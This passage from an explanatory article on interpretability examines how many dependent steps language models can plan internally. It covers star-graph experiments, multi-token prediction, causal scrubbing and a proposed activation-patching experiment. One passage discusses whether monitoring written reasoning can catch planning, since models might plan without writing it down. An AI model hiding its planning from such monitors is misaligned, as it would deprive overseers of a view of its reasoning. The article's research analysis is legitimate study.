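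Kshirsagar compared six conditions to test whether the model used these thoughts. Replacing them with the same fixed vector for every position left performance unchanged, as did replacing them with random noise of a similar size. Removing them made performance slightly worse. Replacing them with zeros reduced the share of legal moves to 9%, or to 1% in the version before reinforcement learning.

A fixed vector contains no information about the board, so the content of the thoughts can't have mattered much for choosing a legal move. The zeros probably disrupted the model because they were so unlike its normal inputs, which fits Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about zero ablation. Without the fixed-vector result, that disruption would have suggested that the model depended on its thoughts. The experiment doesn't test whether the model looked ahead, because Kshirsagar mainly scored whether moves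 were legal, and a move can be legal without serving any later one.

### Why the results may not transfer to text

In a board game, experimenters can use the squares to choose where to intervene. Jenner and colleagues could test the rook's role in the knight sacrifice by changing the activation at h4. A language model, however, has no fixed location for a step such as "get the birth certificate first" and might spread it across several tokens.

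The links in a Sokoban route are also unusually uniform. The network can apply one rule about neighbouring squares repeatedly, and it uses the same weights for every square. By contrast, different facts connect the traveller's passport, birth certificate and letter to the register office. A network that can extend a route across twenty squares may therefore be unable to combine three such requirements.

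The Sokoban network was also trained differently from a language model. It learned from rewards that depended on whether its earlier moves had left the level solvable, whereas a language model trained with teacher forcing predicts each word from the preceding words of the training text, not from its own earlier predictions.

Finally, each chess puzzle has a single winning move, while a request in ordinary language usually has many acceptable first sentences. If an intervention changes the first sentence, the new one may serve the original goal just as well. Written puzzles with strict rules, such as Blocksworld's block-stacking problems, avoid much of this ambiguity.

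## How many dependent steps language models can plan without writing them down

Path-finding puzzles avoid the ambiguity of ordinary text because each has one correct first step, and the experimenter decides how far that step is from the goal. If a model is allowed to write only its first step, it has to do any planning internally. Most of the recent experiments use the star graph, the puzzle Bachmann and Nagarajan used to study teacher forcing.

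### A star graph worked by hand

In a star graph, several paths of equal length leave one central point, the source, and never meet again. The target is the end of one path. Suppose the source is 5, the target is 9, and the prompt lists these connections in random order:

7–9, 5–8, 1–4, 6–0, 2–7, 5–3, 8–1, 3–6, 5–2

The source connects to 8, 3 and 2, and these points alone don't show which one leads to 9. Working forward means following all three paths at once. The path from 8 goes to 1 and then 4, the path from 3 goes to 6 and then 0, and the path from 2 goes to 7 and then 9, so the correct first step is 2.

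Working backward gives the same answer with less effort because it avoids following the other two paths. The target, 9, connects only to 7. The other connection from 7 goes to 2, and 2 connects to the source.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) calls this a depth of three because the path has three connections. Its dependency depth is two, since reaching 9 requires reaching 7, which requires reaching 2. Xu and colleagues leave out graphs whose path has only two connections, because a model could solve them without looking ahead by naming the target's only neighbour.

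### Results by depth

Xu and colleagues numbered the points at random, shuffled the connections and kept the test graphs out of the training data. They varied the depth separately from the number of paths, *k*, which was 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Since a model that picks a random neighbour of the source is right one time in *k*, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

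An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two paths and 0.67 with ten. A model counted as reaching a given depth if, for at least one value of *k*, guessing had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing its score.

The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it only the correct first step, so it couldn't learn to find short paths and then extend the method to longer ones.

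| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth reached | Dependency depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 | 6 |

The size of the graph doesn't explain the failures. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o solved graphs with ten paths of depth three, which have 31 points, but not graphs with two paths of depth six, which have 13. Scale, which Hanna and Ameisen link to planning in grammar, helped more with the number of paths than with their depth. The small transformer failed with ten paths even at depth three, and adding layers, up to a total of 32, didn't help it reach depth four.

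The exact limits in the table are less certain than they look. Qwen3 32B solved depth five with four or five paths but not with two or three, although fewer paths shouldn't make the problem harder. Luck in training may therefore partly determine whether a model finds the method, so more training runs might raise some of the limits. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples, while the small transformer had 100,000, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might help.

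GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, answered with its written reasoning switched off. Its reported limit was seven steps with solved examples and five without them. The researchers couldn't fine-tune it, so they treat seven as a lower bound on what it could learn. Without examples, it still scored above chance at depth six for all five values of *k*, with an average skill of 0.19. None of these scores passed the strict threshold, which is hard to reach with 100 test graphs, but five above-chance scores together are very unlikely to be luck.

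### Learning a method and extending it

Models could apply a method to deeper graphs than the ones they could learn it from. After training on graphs of depth five, Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o also beat chance on graphs up to depth eight, according to the paper, though one passage implies a limit of nine for GPT-4o. When the researchers trained the same models directly on graphs of depth six, the models did no better than chance at that depth.

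Training usually had two stages. A model first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which brought it to chance accuracy. It then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs without improving on new ones. At greater depths, models did not make the jump.

Writing out the steps removed the difficulty. The researchers trained the Qwen models to write the path backwards from the target, and within about 20 training updates the models could solve graphs of depth 20. The researchers also taught the small transformer to do this, then gradually removed the written steps. It could then solve graphs of depth six without writing anything, but only when the graph had two paths.

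Other training data can also help models plan further ahead. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that transformers can learn to search a graph when the training examples are suitable. According to Xu and colleagues, these examples mixed short and long searches, and even small models learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. The models still struggled on larger graphs.

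The architecture itself allows even more. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with *L* layers, where *L* is at least 3, can carry out a form of graph search that looks ahead this many steps:

1 + 2^(*L* − 3)

For eight layers, as in Xu and colleagues' small transformer, this gives 33. Such a network exists, but training may not find it.

Xu and colleagues think their results support monitoring models' written reasoning, because a model that can't plan deeply in its activations has to write its plan down. But the results support this only for methods that a model has to discover from final answers alone. A model trained on easier versions of a problem, or on written solutions, may be able to plan further without writing.

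### What success reveals about the method

A correct first step at depth seven shows that some computation connects it to the target, but not that the model represented each intermediate point in turn. Saparov and colleagues found that their models merged paths instead. For each point, the model stored the set of points reachable from it, and each layer could combine these sets. If every point starts with its immediate neighbours, one merge covers two connections, the next four and the next eight, so a model could solve a path of depth eight in three merges without moving back one point at a time.

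To find out which method their small transformer used, Xu and colleagues measured where its final token attended:

backtracking ratio = attention to connections on the correct path / attention to all connections

In the graph above, three of the nine connections lie on the correct path, so evenly spread attention would give a ratio of one third. The transformer's ratio was well above the ratio expected from even attention when it solved graphs with three or more paths, but almost exactly equal to it when it failed at depth four. In some successful cases, the model also attended to the target in lower layers and to points closer to the source in higher ones.

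Xu and colleagues report no intervention that blocks the attention or replaces what it carries, so the ratio shows where the model reads from but not whether its answer depends on reading the points in that order. Because the ratio adds up attention across all layers, the evidence about order comes only from looking at the attention maps. With two paths, the model also succeeded with an even ratio of about 0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may have checked one path and, if that failed, chosen the other.

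On graphs deeper than those they had trained on, fine-tuned models often named a point further along the correct path, such as 7 instead of 2 in the graph above. These answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors. A model that worked backwards from the target and ran out of steps would make this kind of mistake. It would also tend to stop at a fixed distance from the target, a more specific prediction to test.

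### Why next-token training can miss the first step

Bachmann and Nagarajan use the name *Clever Hans cheat* for the shortcut of looking up each point from the previous one. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. To check whether their models used this shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan started the answer with a random neighbour of the source. On most types of graph, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it didn't lead to the target.

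One argument is that the first step alone is a weak training signal because the model has to get several operations right at once. If it has to combine *l* operations, with *C* candidates for each, there are *Cˡ* possible combinations, and one wrong operation usually makes the answer wrong. With ten candidates for each of five operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and the training error doesn't improve until all five operations are correct.

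Xu and colleagues' experiment helps separate the two problems. Their models never saw the later points in the answer, so they could not learn this shortcut, but they still failed beyond a few steps. The weak signal from the first step therefore seems enough to cause failure on its own.

The two studies' results also agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed even with two paths of length five. Bachmann and Nagarajan count the source in this length, so it corresponds to a depth of four, where Xu and colleagues' small transformer also failed.

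When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier steps during training, one successful model learned the later points of the path before the earlier ones. They take this as a sign that it had learned to work backwards from the target. The 2024 follow-up reports that hiding the earlier steps didn't work consistently.

### Reverse reasoning with multi-token prediction

*Multi-token prediction* trains a model to predict several coming tokens from the same point in the text. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave their models a separate output for each of the next *k* tokens and averaged the prediction errors:

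loss at token *t* = −(1/*k*) Σₘ₌₁ᵏ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

With *k* = 1, this is ordinary next-token training. The trained model answers questions using only its next-token output, so it still writes one token at a time.

On star graphs with two paths of five points, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% (chance level) to 100%. Huang and colleagues also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate point, so the model can't just look up the next one. On these trees, ordinary training did improve with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. So its advantage must come from more than preventing the Clever Hans cheat.

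The benefit varied across other tasks. With seven predicted tokens, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% on a logic task but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, in which the model combines numbers to reach a target.

To explain the advantage, the researchers analysed a simplified two-layer transformer. One of its prompts was:

3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

The first eight numbers are four connections, 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The last two are the target, 0, and the source, 3. The correct next point is 6, and the model finds it in two steps:

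1. In the first layer, the final 3 reads the token before it, which is the target, 0. The 0 in the connection 6→0 also reads the token before it, which is 6.
2. In the second layer, the final position searches the connections for 0 and reads the 6 stored there.

Huang and colleagues call this *reverse reasoning*. Multi-token training helps the model learn it because the extra output must predict the target, which always comes just before the source in the prompt, so the first layer can learn to read the previous token before the second layer has learned anything useful. With ordinary training, the model must predict 6, which never appears in that position, so early training pushes the first layer away from it. The proof covers a simplified model in which the extra output reads the first layer directly and the two layers learn one after the other.

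This circuit makes only one backward lookup, from the target to its neighbour. The problem has a dependency depth of one, and Xu and colleagues would have excluded it because they would count it as requiring no look-ahead. The proof explains how training can teach a model to start from the target, but not how the model learns to continue through several points.

Huang and colleagues also trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths of depth four. When trained to predict three tokens at a time, it solved every test graph, while ordinary training gave 20%, which is chance. The successful model attended mainly to the target, in layers 3 and 4, while the other attended mainly to the source, in layers 7 and 8. They report no patching or ablation, so it remains unknown whether the successful model used the intermediate points in order.

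Multi-token training also provides information that Xu and colleagues withheld. In one example, the path from source to target is 49, 63, 31, 73, 18. At the source, 49, the model's three outputs have to predict 63, 31 and 73. Since 73 is next to the target, 18, the model can learn to find it with a single lookup. Training rewards progress on separate parts of the path, even if the model can't yet find the first step.

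### Testing the steps in between

In an earlier study, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) did intervene on intermediate steps. They used ordinary next-token training to teach a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths from the root of a 16-point tree to one of its ends. The model found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Unlike in a star graph, the paths varied in length and could branch at several points, so the model could learn from short problems and couldn't always look up the next point.

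Brinkmann and colleagues propose that the model starts at the goal and climbs one connection per layer. The first layer copies the upper point of each connection to the position of the lower one. Each later layer finds the point above the one the model has just reached. With six layers, the model can climb five connections before it chooses its next step.

They tested this with *causal scrubbing*, which replaces an activation with one that should carry the same information if the hypothesis is correct. For example, the third layer should write the point two connections above the goal. Its output should therefore be interchangeable between two trees that have the same point in that place, even if the rest of the trees differ. The researchers made such replacements and calculated how much of the model's performance remained:

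performance recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here *L* is the prediction error, measured after the replacement, for random guesses, or for the unaltered model. For paths of up to five connections, the model kept almost 100% of its performance.

On longer paths, the model also worked backwards from other points in parallel. It stored these partial routes at tokens whose original information it no longer needed. Replacing the activations there with those from another tree had no effect or a very small one for paths of up to five connections, but a substantial effect for longer ones.

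This is much better evidence of ordered intermediate steps than an attention map, because the replacements test what each layer contributes. However, a layer that contributed nothing would also pass the scrubbing test, since replacing its output wouldn't hurt performance. A more convincing test would insert a *different* intermediate point and predict which wrong first step the model would then choose. The model was also tiny and trained only to solve trees, so the result shows what a transformer can learn, not what a language model trained on ordinary text does.

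### Future steps in Blocksworld

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for future steps in language models first trained on ordinary text. They used Blocksworld, a task in which a player moves coloured blocks one at a time to reach a goal arrangement. Moving a lower block requires moving the blocks above it first. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, which completed 61% and 63% of the hardest problems. These problems had six blocks and six steps, with picking up a block and putting it down counted as separate steps.

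The researchers trained probes on 400 problems that the models had solved. At the first step, the best probe on Llama-2 predicted the block in the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guesses among six colours. Accuracy was generally lower for steps further ahead.

This doesn't show that the model had planned the sixth step. That step names the block that the last block will go on, and the prompt already contains the goal arrangement, so a probe might find the answer in a stored copy of the goal. Men and colleagues don't report how well one could predict the step from the text alone. They held back a fifth of the problems for testing, so the accuracy rests on about 80 cases.

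They also intervened on attention. In an attention head, each earlier token has a *key*, a vector that helps determine how much later tokens attend to it. The researchers set the keys for all the block names in earlier steps to zero, in every layer. They then restored the keys for one step at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct next block:

impact of step *i* on step *t* = probability with only step *i* restored − probability with no earlier step restored

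Restoring step two raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24, and restoring step three raised that of the correct fifth step by 0.46. Men and colleagues take this as causal evidence of look-ahead. But a model that chose each move without planning ahead would also need its earlier moves, because they determine where the blocks are now. The method also doesn't fully block attention to a token, because setting its key to zero gives it an attention score of zero, which still becomes a positive weight.

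The intervention changed the model's access to past steps but not its information about future ones, so it can't show whether the information the probe found about the sixth step influenced the first.

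## An experiment to separate a chain of dependent steps from implicit planning

Hanna and Ameisen changed a planned noun and recorded the article before it, which tests a single link. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced intermediate points along a path, but in a tiny transformer trained only on trees. To find out whether a language model follows a chain of requirements, a researcher would have to change the goal, control the intermediate step and record the first word, all in one model. This section proposes an experiment that combines published methods to do this. Its prompts are illustrations, and its probabilities are invented.

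### A market where one item buys another

The task needs a goal W that requires an intermediate step M, which in turn requires the first output F. A small market where people swap goods would provide this:

> A lamp or a bell costs a rope. A clock or a mirror costs a hat. A kite or a drum costs a bowl. A rope costs a shell, a hat costs a coin, and a bowl costs a leaf. Ana wants something to read by after dark. In order, Ana gets a

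The correct continuation is "shell, a rope and a lamp". W is the lamp, M is the rope and F is the shell, so the first word has a dependency depth of two. A star graph of depth three has the same structure and could replace the market. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3 8B handled one more link than this task requires, so an open model of that size could probably learn it.

The prompt describes the lamp Ana wants without naming it. If it named the lamp, changing the activation at that word would be much like editing the prompt, which was the problem with replacing "fright" with "fear" in the couplets. Because the prompt only describes the lamp, the model has to infer "lamp", and the researcher can look for that result at a later token.

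The researcher would shuffle the arbitrary prices and change the items from one market to the next, so the model can't rely on a familiar pairing of goal and first step. A rope can buy either a lamp or a bell, so the model still needs information about the goal when it reaches the last word.

Four variants of the lamp prompt change the goal and the intermediate step separately:

| Prompt | Change from the lamp prompt | Correct answer |
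|---|---|---|
| Lamp | None | shell, rope, lamp |
| Clock | Ana wants something to tell the time by | coin, hat, clock |
| Bell | Ana wants something to ring for dinner | shell, rope, bell |
| Hat-for-lamp | A lamp costs a hat and a clock costs a rope | coin, hat, lamp |
| Coin-for-rope | A rope costs a coin and a hat costs a shell | coin, rope, lamp |

The bell prompt changes W but not M, the hat-for-lamp prompt changes M but not W, and the clock prompt changes both.

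Before changing any activations, the researcher would check that the model usually gets the first word right in all five versions. If it is right no more than one time in three, it isn't choosing that word to reach the goal, so there is no chain to look for.

### What each kind of planning predicts

The researcher first has to find where the model holds W and M, by patching different layers and token positions on prompts set aside for the search. The site for W has to come before the site for M, in layer or in position, because otherwise W couldn't affect M. The main test then has four runs:

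1. The model completes the lamp prompt normally, and the researcher records its activation for M.
2. The model completes the lamp prompt with W replaced by its value from the clock prompt.
3. The researcher repeats this patch but also puts back the value of M recorded in the first run.
4. The researcher leaves W alone and replaces M with the value it took in the second run.

The three accounts of the model make different predictions about these runs:

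| Intervention on the lamp prompt | Implicit planning | One-link plan | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch W | "Shell" stays, but the last word changes | "Shell" becomes "coin" | "Shell" becomes "coin" |
| Patch W and hold M | "Shell" stays | "Shell" becomes "coin" | "Shell" stays |
| Patch M and keep W | "Shell" stays | "Shell" stays | "Shell" becomes "coin" |

A model that gets the first word right must be using the description of the goal somehow, but under implicit planning it could use the description twice, once to choose "shell" and once to store "lamp" for the end of the answer. If a patch to the stored "lamp" changes only the last word, the model is keeping "lamp" for later and isn't using it to choose the first word.

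A one-link plan is possible even though the prices are new in every market. While reading the price list, the model could work out that a lamp ultimately takes a shell, and do the same for the other five goods, before it reads what Ana wants. Preparing all six answers because one is likely to be useful would be implicit planning. Once the model read the goal, it could find "shell" with a single lookup. Saparov and colleagues' transformers merged paths instead of following them point by point, which suggests that this is a real possibility. In that case, the rope would have mattered while the model read the prices but not when it chose its first word.

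A model may also use more than one route, so results between the extremes are likely. The researcher needs to measure how much of the effect goes through each route.

Hanna and Ameisen's first condition requires that the same W also affect the last word. To test this, the researcher replaces W with its value from the bell prompt, forces the text "shell, a rope and a", and lets the model write the next word. The earlier words stay the same and fit both a lamp and a bell, so a switch to "bell" can't be a response to different wording. If the last word stays "lamp", the model may have gone back to the description of what Ana wants. Blocking attention to that description, as Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the end of a line, would help check this.

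### Total, direct and mediated effects

Suppose that "coin" has a probability of 0.05 as the first word of the lamp prompt, and that patching W raises this to 0.65. When the researcher patches W but holds M at its original value, the probability rises only to 0.10. Most of the effect of patching W on the first word therefore seems to depend on M.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, gives the standard definitions for this kind of comparison. Let *p*(*w*, *m*) be the probability of "coin" when W has the value *w* and M has the value *m*. The first two effects are:

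total effect = *p*(clock, hat) − *p*(lamp, rope) = 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60

direct effect = *p*(clock, rope) − *p*(lamp, rope) = 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05

The direct effect is about 8% of the total, but this doesn't mean that the mediated effect is the other 92%. To measure the mediated effect, the researcher needs the fourth run, which leaves W at "lamp" and changes only M. Suppose that "coin" then has a probability of 0.45:

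mediated effect = *p*(lamp, hat) − *p*(lamp, rope) = 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40

The direct and mediated effects add up to 0.45, which is 0.15 less than the total effect, because W and M interact. Changing the rope to a hat raises the probability by 0.40 when the goal is a lamp, but by 0.55 (from 0.10 to 0.65) when the goal is a clock. The mediated share of the total effect is therefore 67% when measured with the lamp as the goal and 92% with the clock.

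Pearl proves a relationship that does hold when effects interact. The total effect equals the direct effect minus the mediated effect of the *reverse* change, in which the researcher starts from the clock and hat and changes M back to the rope:

0.60 = 0.05 − (0.10 − 0.65)

In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and mediated effects add up to the total. Neural networks aren't linear, so the two effects may not add up to the total.

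One of Pearl's examples shows how large the discrepancy can be. A patient takes aspirin only if given a certain treatment, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the treatment does nothing if the patient still takes no aspirin. If aspirin does nothing on its own, the mediated effect is also zero, even though the treatment and aspirin together cure the patient. The same could happen in a model that selects "coin" only when the goal and the intermediate step both support it. Holding M fixed would then block the effect of patching W, as in a chain, but patching M alone would do nothing, so the experiment needs both tests.

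Interaction can also make the direct and mediated effects add up to more than the total effect. If either W or M alone were enough to produce "coin", both effects might be close to 0.60.

Pearl also distinguishes the *natural* direct effect, which holds M at the value it would have had without the change, from a *controlled* direct effect, which holds M at a value the experimenter chooses. With M held at the hat, changing W from the lamp to the clock raises the probability of "coin" from 0.45 to 0.65, a direct effect of 0.20 instead of 0.05. A claim that the direct effect is small is therefore incomplete without the value of M.

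Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because researchers would need to see the same patient both with and without the treatment, but a language model can process the same prompt under every condition. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this to study gender bias in GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", which raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1. To measure a neuron's mediated effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they used "man" in the prompt but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse".

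In GPT-2, the two effects nearly added up to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear. This might not hold for the market task, where the model must combine a goal with a price.

The choice of scale matters too. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles a probability, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 barely changes it, although both add 0.05. Converting the invented probabilities to log odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], gives:

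| Effect | Difference in probability | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.60 | 3.56 |
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Mediated | 0.40 | 2.74 |
| Direct + mediated | 0.45 | 3.49 |

On the log-odds scale, the effects are almost additive, so most of the apparent interaction came from measuring the effects as probabilities. The direct effect also grows from 8% to 21% of the total.

Changing the scale doesn't solve the problem in general. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers have used two definitions of the mediated effect. Vig and colleagues change the mediator but not the input, which corresponds to the 0.40 above. The 2022 paper uses the other definition, which corresponds to the 0.55. On a log-odds scale, its direct and mediated effects add up to the total effect even when they interact.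 A study of the market task should publish all four probabilities so readers can calculate either version.

### Comparing the model with a small program

Patching W from one prompt to another is an *interchange intervention*, which means an activation patch that tests a specific hypothesis about what an activation represents. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple program, makes the same replacement in the program and the model, and checks whether they give the same answer. The program for a chain has two steps:

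M = price of W

F = price of M

For a one-link plan, the program would look up F from W in a table of final answers. A program is a *causal abstraction* of the model if its steps correspond to activations in the model, and changing a step or its corresponding activations has matching effects across many inputs. The program leaves out most of what the network computes but correctly describes how these variables affect one another. A common score is the share of interchange interventions in which the program correctly predicts the model's output.

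The experiment needs pairs of prompts for which the hypotheses make different predictions. When the researcher patches W from the clock prompt into the lamp prompt, every hypothesis in which W affects F predicts "coin". But accidentally transferring the word "coin" itself would produce the same result. The activation at the end of the clock prompt might already contain the goal, the hat and the coin, in which case the patch would change all three.

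The hat-for-lamp prompt can reveal this mistake. A lamp costs a hat in that market, so the correct first word is "coin", as it is in the clock prompt. But if the researcher moves only the *goal* from the clock prompt into the hat-for-lamp prompt, the answer should be "shell", because a clock there costs a rope. If the model does answer "shell", the patch can't simply have copied the word from the other run, because neither original prompt leads to "shell". The model must have combined the new goal with the prices in the hat-for-lamp prompt.

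The coin-for-rope prompt allows the same check for M. Like the clock prompt's answer, its answer starts with "coin", but a hat in its market costs a shell. Moving only "hat" into this prompt should therefore produce "shell".

To test a longer chain, the researcher would add another item. Suppose a lamp costs a rope, a rope costs a jar, and a jar costs a shell. If the model goes through every link, holding the jar fixed should block the effects of changing the lamp or the rope. Holding the rope fixed should block the effect of changing the lamp, but changing the jar should still change the first word. If the model has merged the last two prices, it can go directly from the rope to the shell, and holding the jar fixed will not block those effects, so the experiment can detect a plan with fewer links than the puzzle.

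### The swap from Texas to California

Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features in the question about Dallas with California features from a matching question about Oakland. This edited an intermediate step, as the market experiment would do with M.

The Dallas study also shows how to check whether a change is specific. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that prompt the model to name a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that prompt the model to name a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. Similarly, in the market, changing W should change M but have little effect on any features that only prompt the model to name an item.

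Some substitutions needed a stronger intervention than others, particularly those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the non-state concepts may fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt activated. The replacement for the rope should therefore be another item with a price in the market, such as the hat.

The researchers also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. Grouping them afterwards would have let the researchers choose a grouping that made the results look neat. Their method also fixes some internal activations at altered values, which partly guarantees that those activations agree with the attribution graph.

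The Dallas chain is still an inference rather than a plan, because the model doesn't choose any earlier word in order to reach "Austin". In the market task, "lamp" comes last in the answer, and the experiment tests whether it determines the first word. If W affected "shell" but not the later "lamp", the market task would also be only a two-step question about prices.

### Controls and the errors they prevent

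**Random directions.** Any large change to an activation may disrupt the model, and a disrupted model sometimes gives the predicted answer by accident. The researcher should therefore repeat each intervention with random directions of the same size at the same site. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to steer the moves of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid world. The model made the intended move in 3.6% of cases, but random directions of the same size had the same success rate, so the result is not evidence of even a weak steering effect.

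Holding M fixed requires its own control, in which an equally large random part of the activation is held fixed instead. The control should leave the probability of "coin" near 0.65. If the probability also falls to 0.10 in the control, the original result doesn't depend on the rope.

The experiment needs controls with unrelated targets, because a patch could make "shell" less likely without carrying any information about the clock. In a market with only two chains, that alone would make "coin" more likely, so the market includes a third chain, with the bowl and the leaf. A patch from the clock prompt should raise "coin" much more than "leaf", while a patch from a kite prompt should favour "leaf". The researcher should also insert a goal that belongs to a different market and has no price in this one. If that often produces "coin", the patch is changing the model's default guess.

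Askari and colleagues used a related control on their delivery-route network. They steered points from distant parts of the future route, and the immediate choice did not change. In the market, the researcher could similarly change the activation for an item that plays no part in Ana's purchase.

The researcher steers at **several strengths**, because a single one may be too weak to do anything or strong enough to disrupt the text. A convincing effect would grow steadily over a range of strengths at which the model still writes a sensible list. It should also appear when the steering is about as large as the natural difference between the activations for the lamp and clock prompts.

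Searching 40 layers, five token positions and four strengths means trying 800 combinations, and the best is likely to look good partly by chance. The researcher should use one set of markets to choose the sites and strengths, then test that choice once on held-out markets with different items. Prompts from the same market share words and prices, so the researcher should treat each market as one unit when computing intervals, as Ma and Rui did with each prompt pair.

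If patching W changes the first word to "coin", the model will probably continue with "hat" just because a coin buys a hat. The researcher can rule this out by forcing the original text, "shell, a rope and a", as in the rabbit experiment with the fixed line, and measuring the probability of each later word at the point where the model would write it.

Altering the text of a model's reasoning can strongly influence its choice. In one experiment, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched when its original move had a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mainly from the sentence's content.

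### How an intervention can mislead

Holding M fixed is the most difficult part of the experiment. The simplest way would be to replace the model's entire activation at the site for M with its activation from the ordinary lamp run, but that activation may also carry W and anything else the model uses to produce its first word. Replacing all of it could restore "shell" even if the model was using a direct link from the lamp to the shell, which would make a one-link plan look like a chain.

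The researcher therefore has to hold fixed only the part of the activation that represents the rope, using features or a *subspace* (a small set of directions). But patching a subspace can change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

A simplified activation with two numbers shows how. The first number is −1 for the rope and +1 for the hat, but no later layer reads it. The second number strongly affects the first word, but it's 0 in both runs, so it never distinguishes the rope from the hat. The activations are:

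rope = (−1, 0)

hat = (1, 0)

Now suppose the researcher chooses a direction halfway between the two:

**d** = (1, 1)/√2

Along this direction, the rope has a value of −1/√2 and the hat has a value of 1/√2. To change the first value to the second, the patch adds √2 × **d**, which is (1, 1):

patched activation = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

After the patch, the second number is 1, a value it had in neither run. The output changes because the patch has turned a difference that had no effect into a signal that affects later layers. This doesn't show that the model uses this direction to represent the intermediate step.

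Replacing the whole activation avoids the problem, because it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. A subspace patch that works much better than a patch of the full activation is therefore suspicious. The risk is greater when the researcher uses an optimiser to find the subspace, because the optimiser may find any direction that produces the desired output. The researcher can measure how often the search succeeds without a real variable to find by running it on a network with random weights, or for a property the model has no reason to represent.

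Even a correctly chosen patch may make the model respond erratically. When the researcher changes the lamp to the clock and holds M at the rope, the model has a goal and an intermediate step that don't match the prices in the prompt. Shuffling the prices during training helps, because the model will have seen other markets where a clock costs a rope. The researcher can also check whether the probability lost by "coin" goes to "shell" or spreads to unrelated words. If the model uses a chain, it should go to "shell".

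Other parts of the model may also compensate for the change. Heimersheim and Nanda described backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. In the market example, the model might store "hat" at a second position after the patch to W. If the researcher holds M fixed only at the first position, the second copy can still produce "coin", and a chain will look like a one-link plan.

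For example, the probability of "coin" might fall from 0.65 to 0.40 when the researcher holds one copy of M, and to 0.10 with both held. The researcher could look for extra copies by training probes for M at other layers and positions, then hold every site where "hat" appears after the patch to W. Ma and Rui's path patching could show which of these sites pass information to the first word. Holding only the copies of M would be more specific than freezing every other feature, which Hanna and Ameisen did in Qwen-3.

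### What a null result shows

If patching W has no effect on the first word, the model may have chosen "shell" without using its representation of the goal. Alternatively, the patch may have failed to change that representation, or the model may have used another copy of it. This result is therefore compatible with all three kinds of planning.

Okcu and colleagues' grid-world study shows how hard these explanations can be to separate. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers used the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of this reasoning to predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning.

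The researchers then tried to change the move by editing the activations at the same tokens. They tried steering, and they also replaced a small subspace with its value from another decision. This replacement never produced the intended move. Replacing the entire activation at all of these tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. By contrast, when they kept the prompt but used part of the written reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67. The move that the prompt originally led to received 0.13 to 0.17.

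The model may still have used the information in those activations. The successful predictions were about how decisive the model was, while the edits were meant to change which move it made. A direction that shows how decisive the model is may contain nothing about whether it will move left or right.

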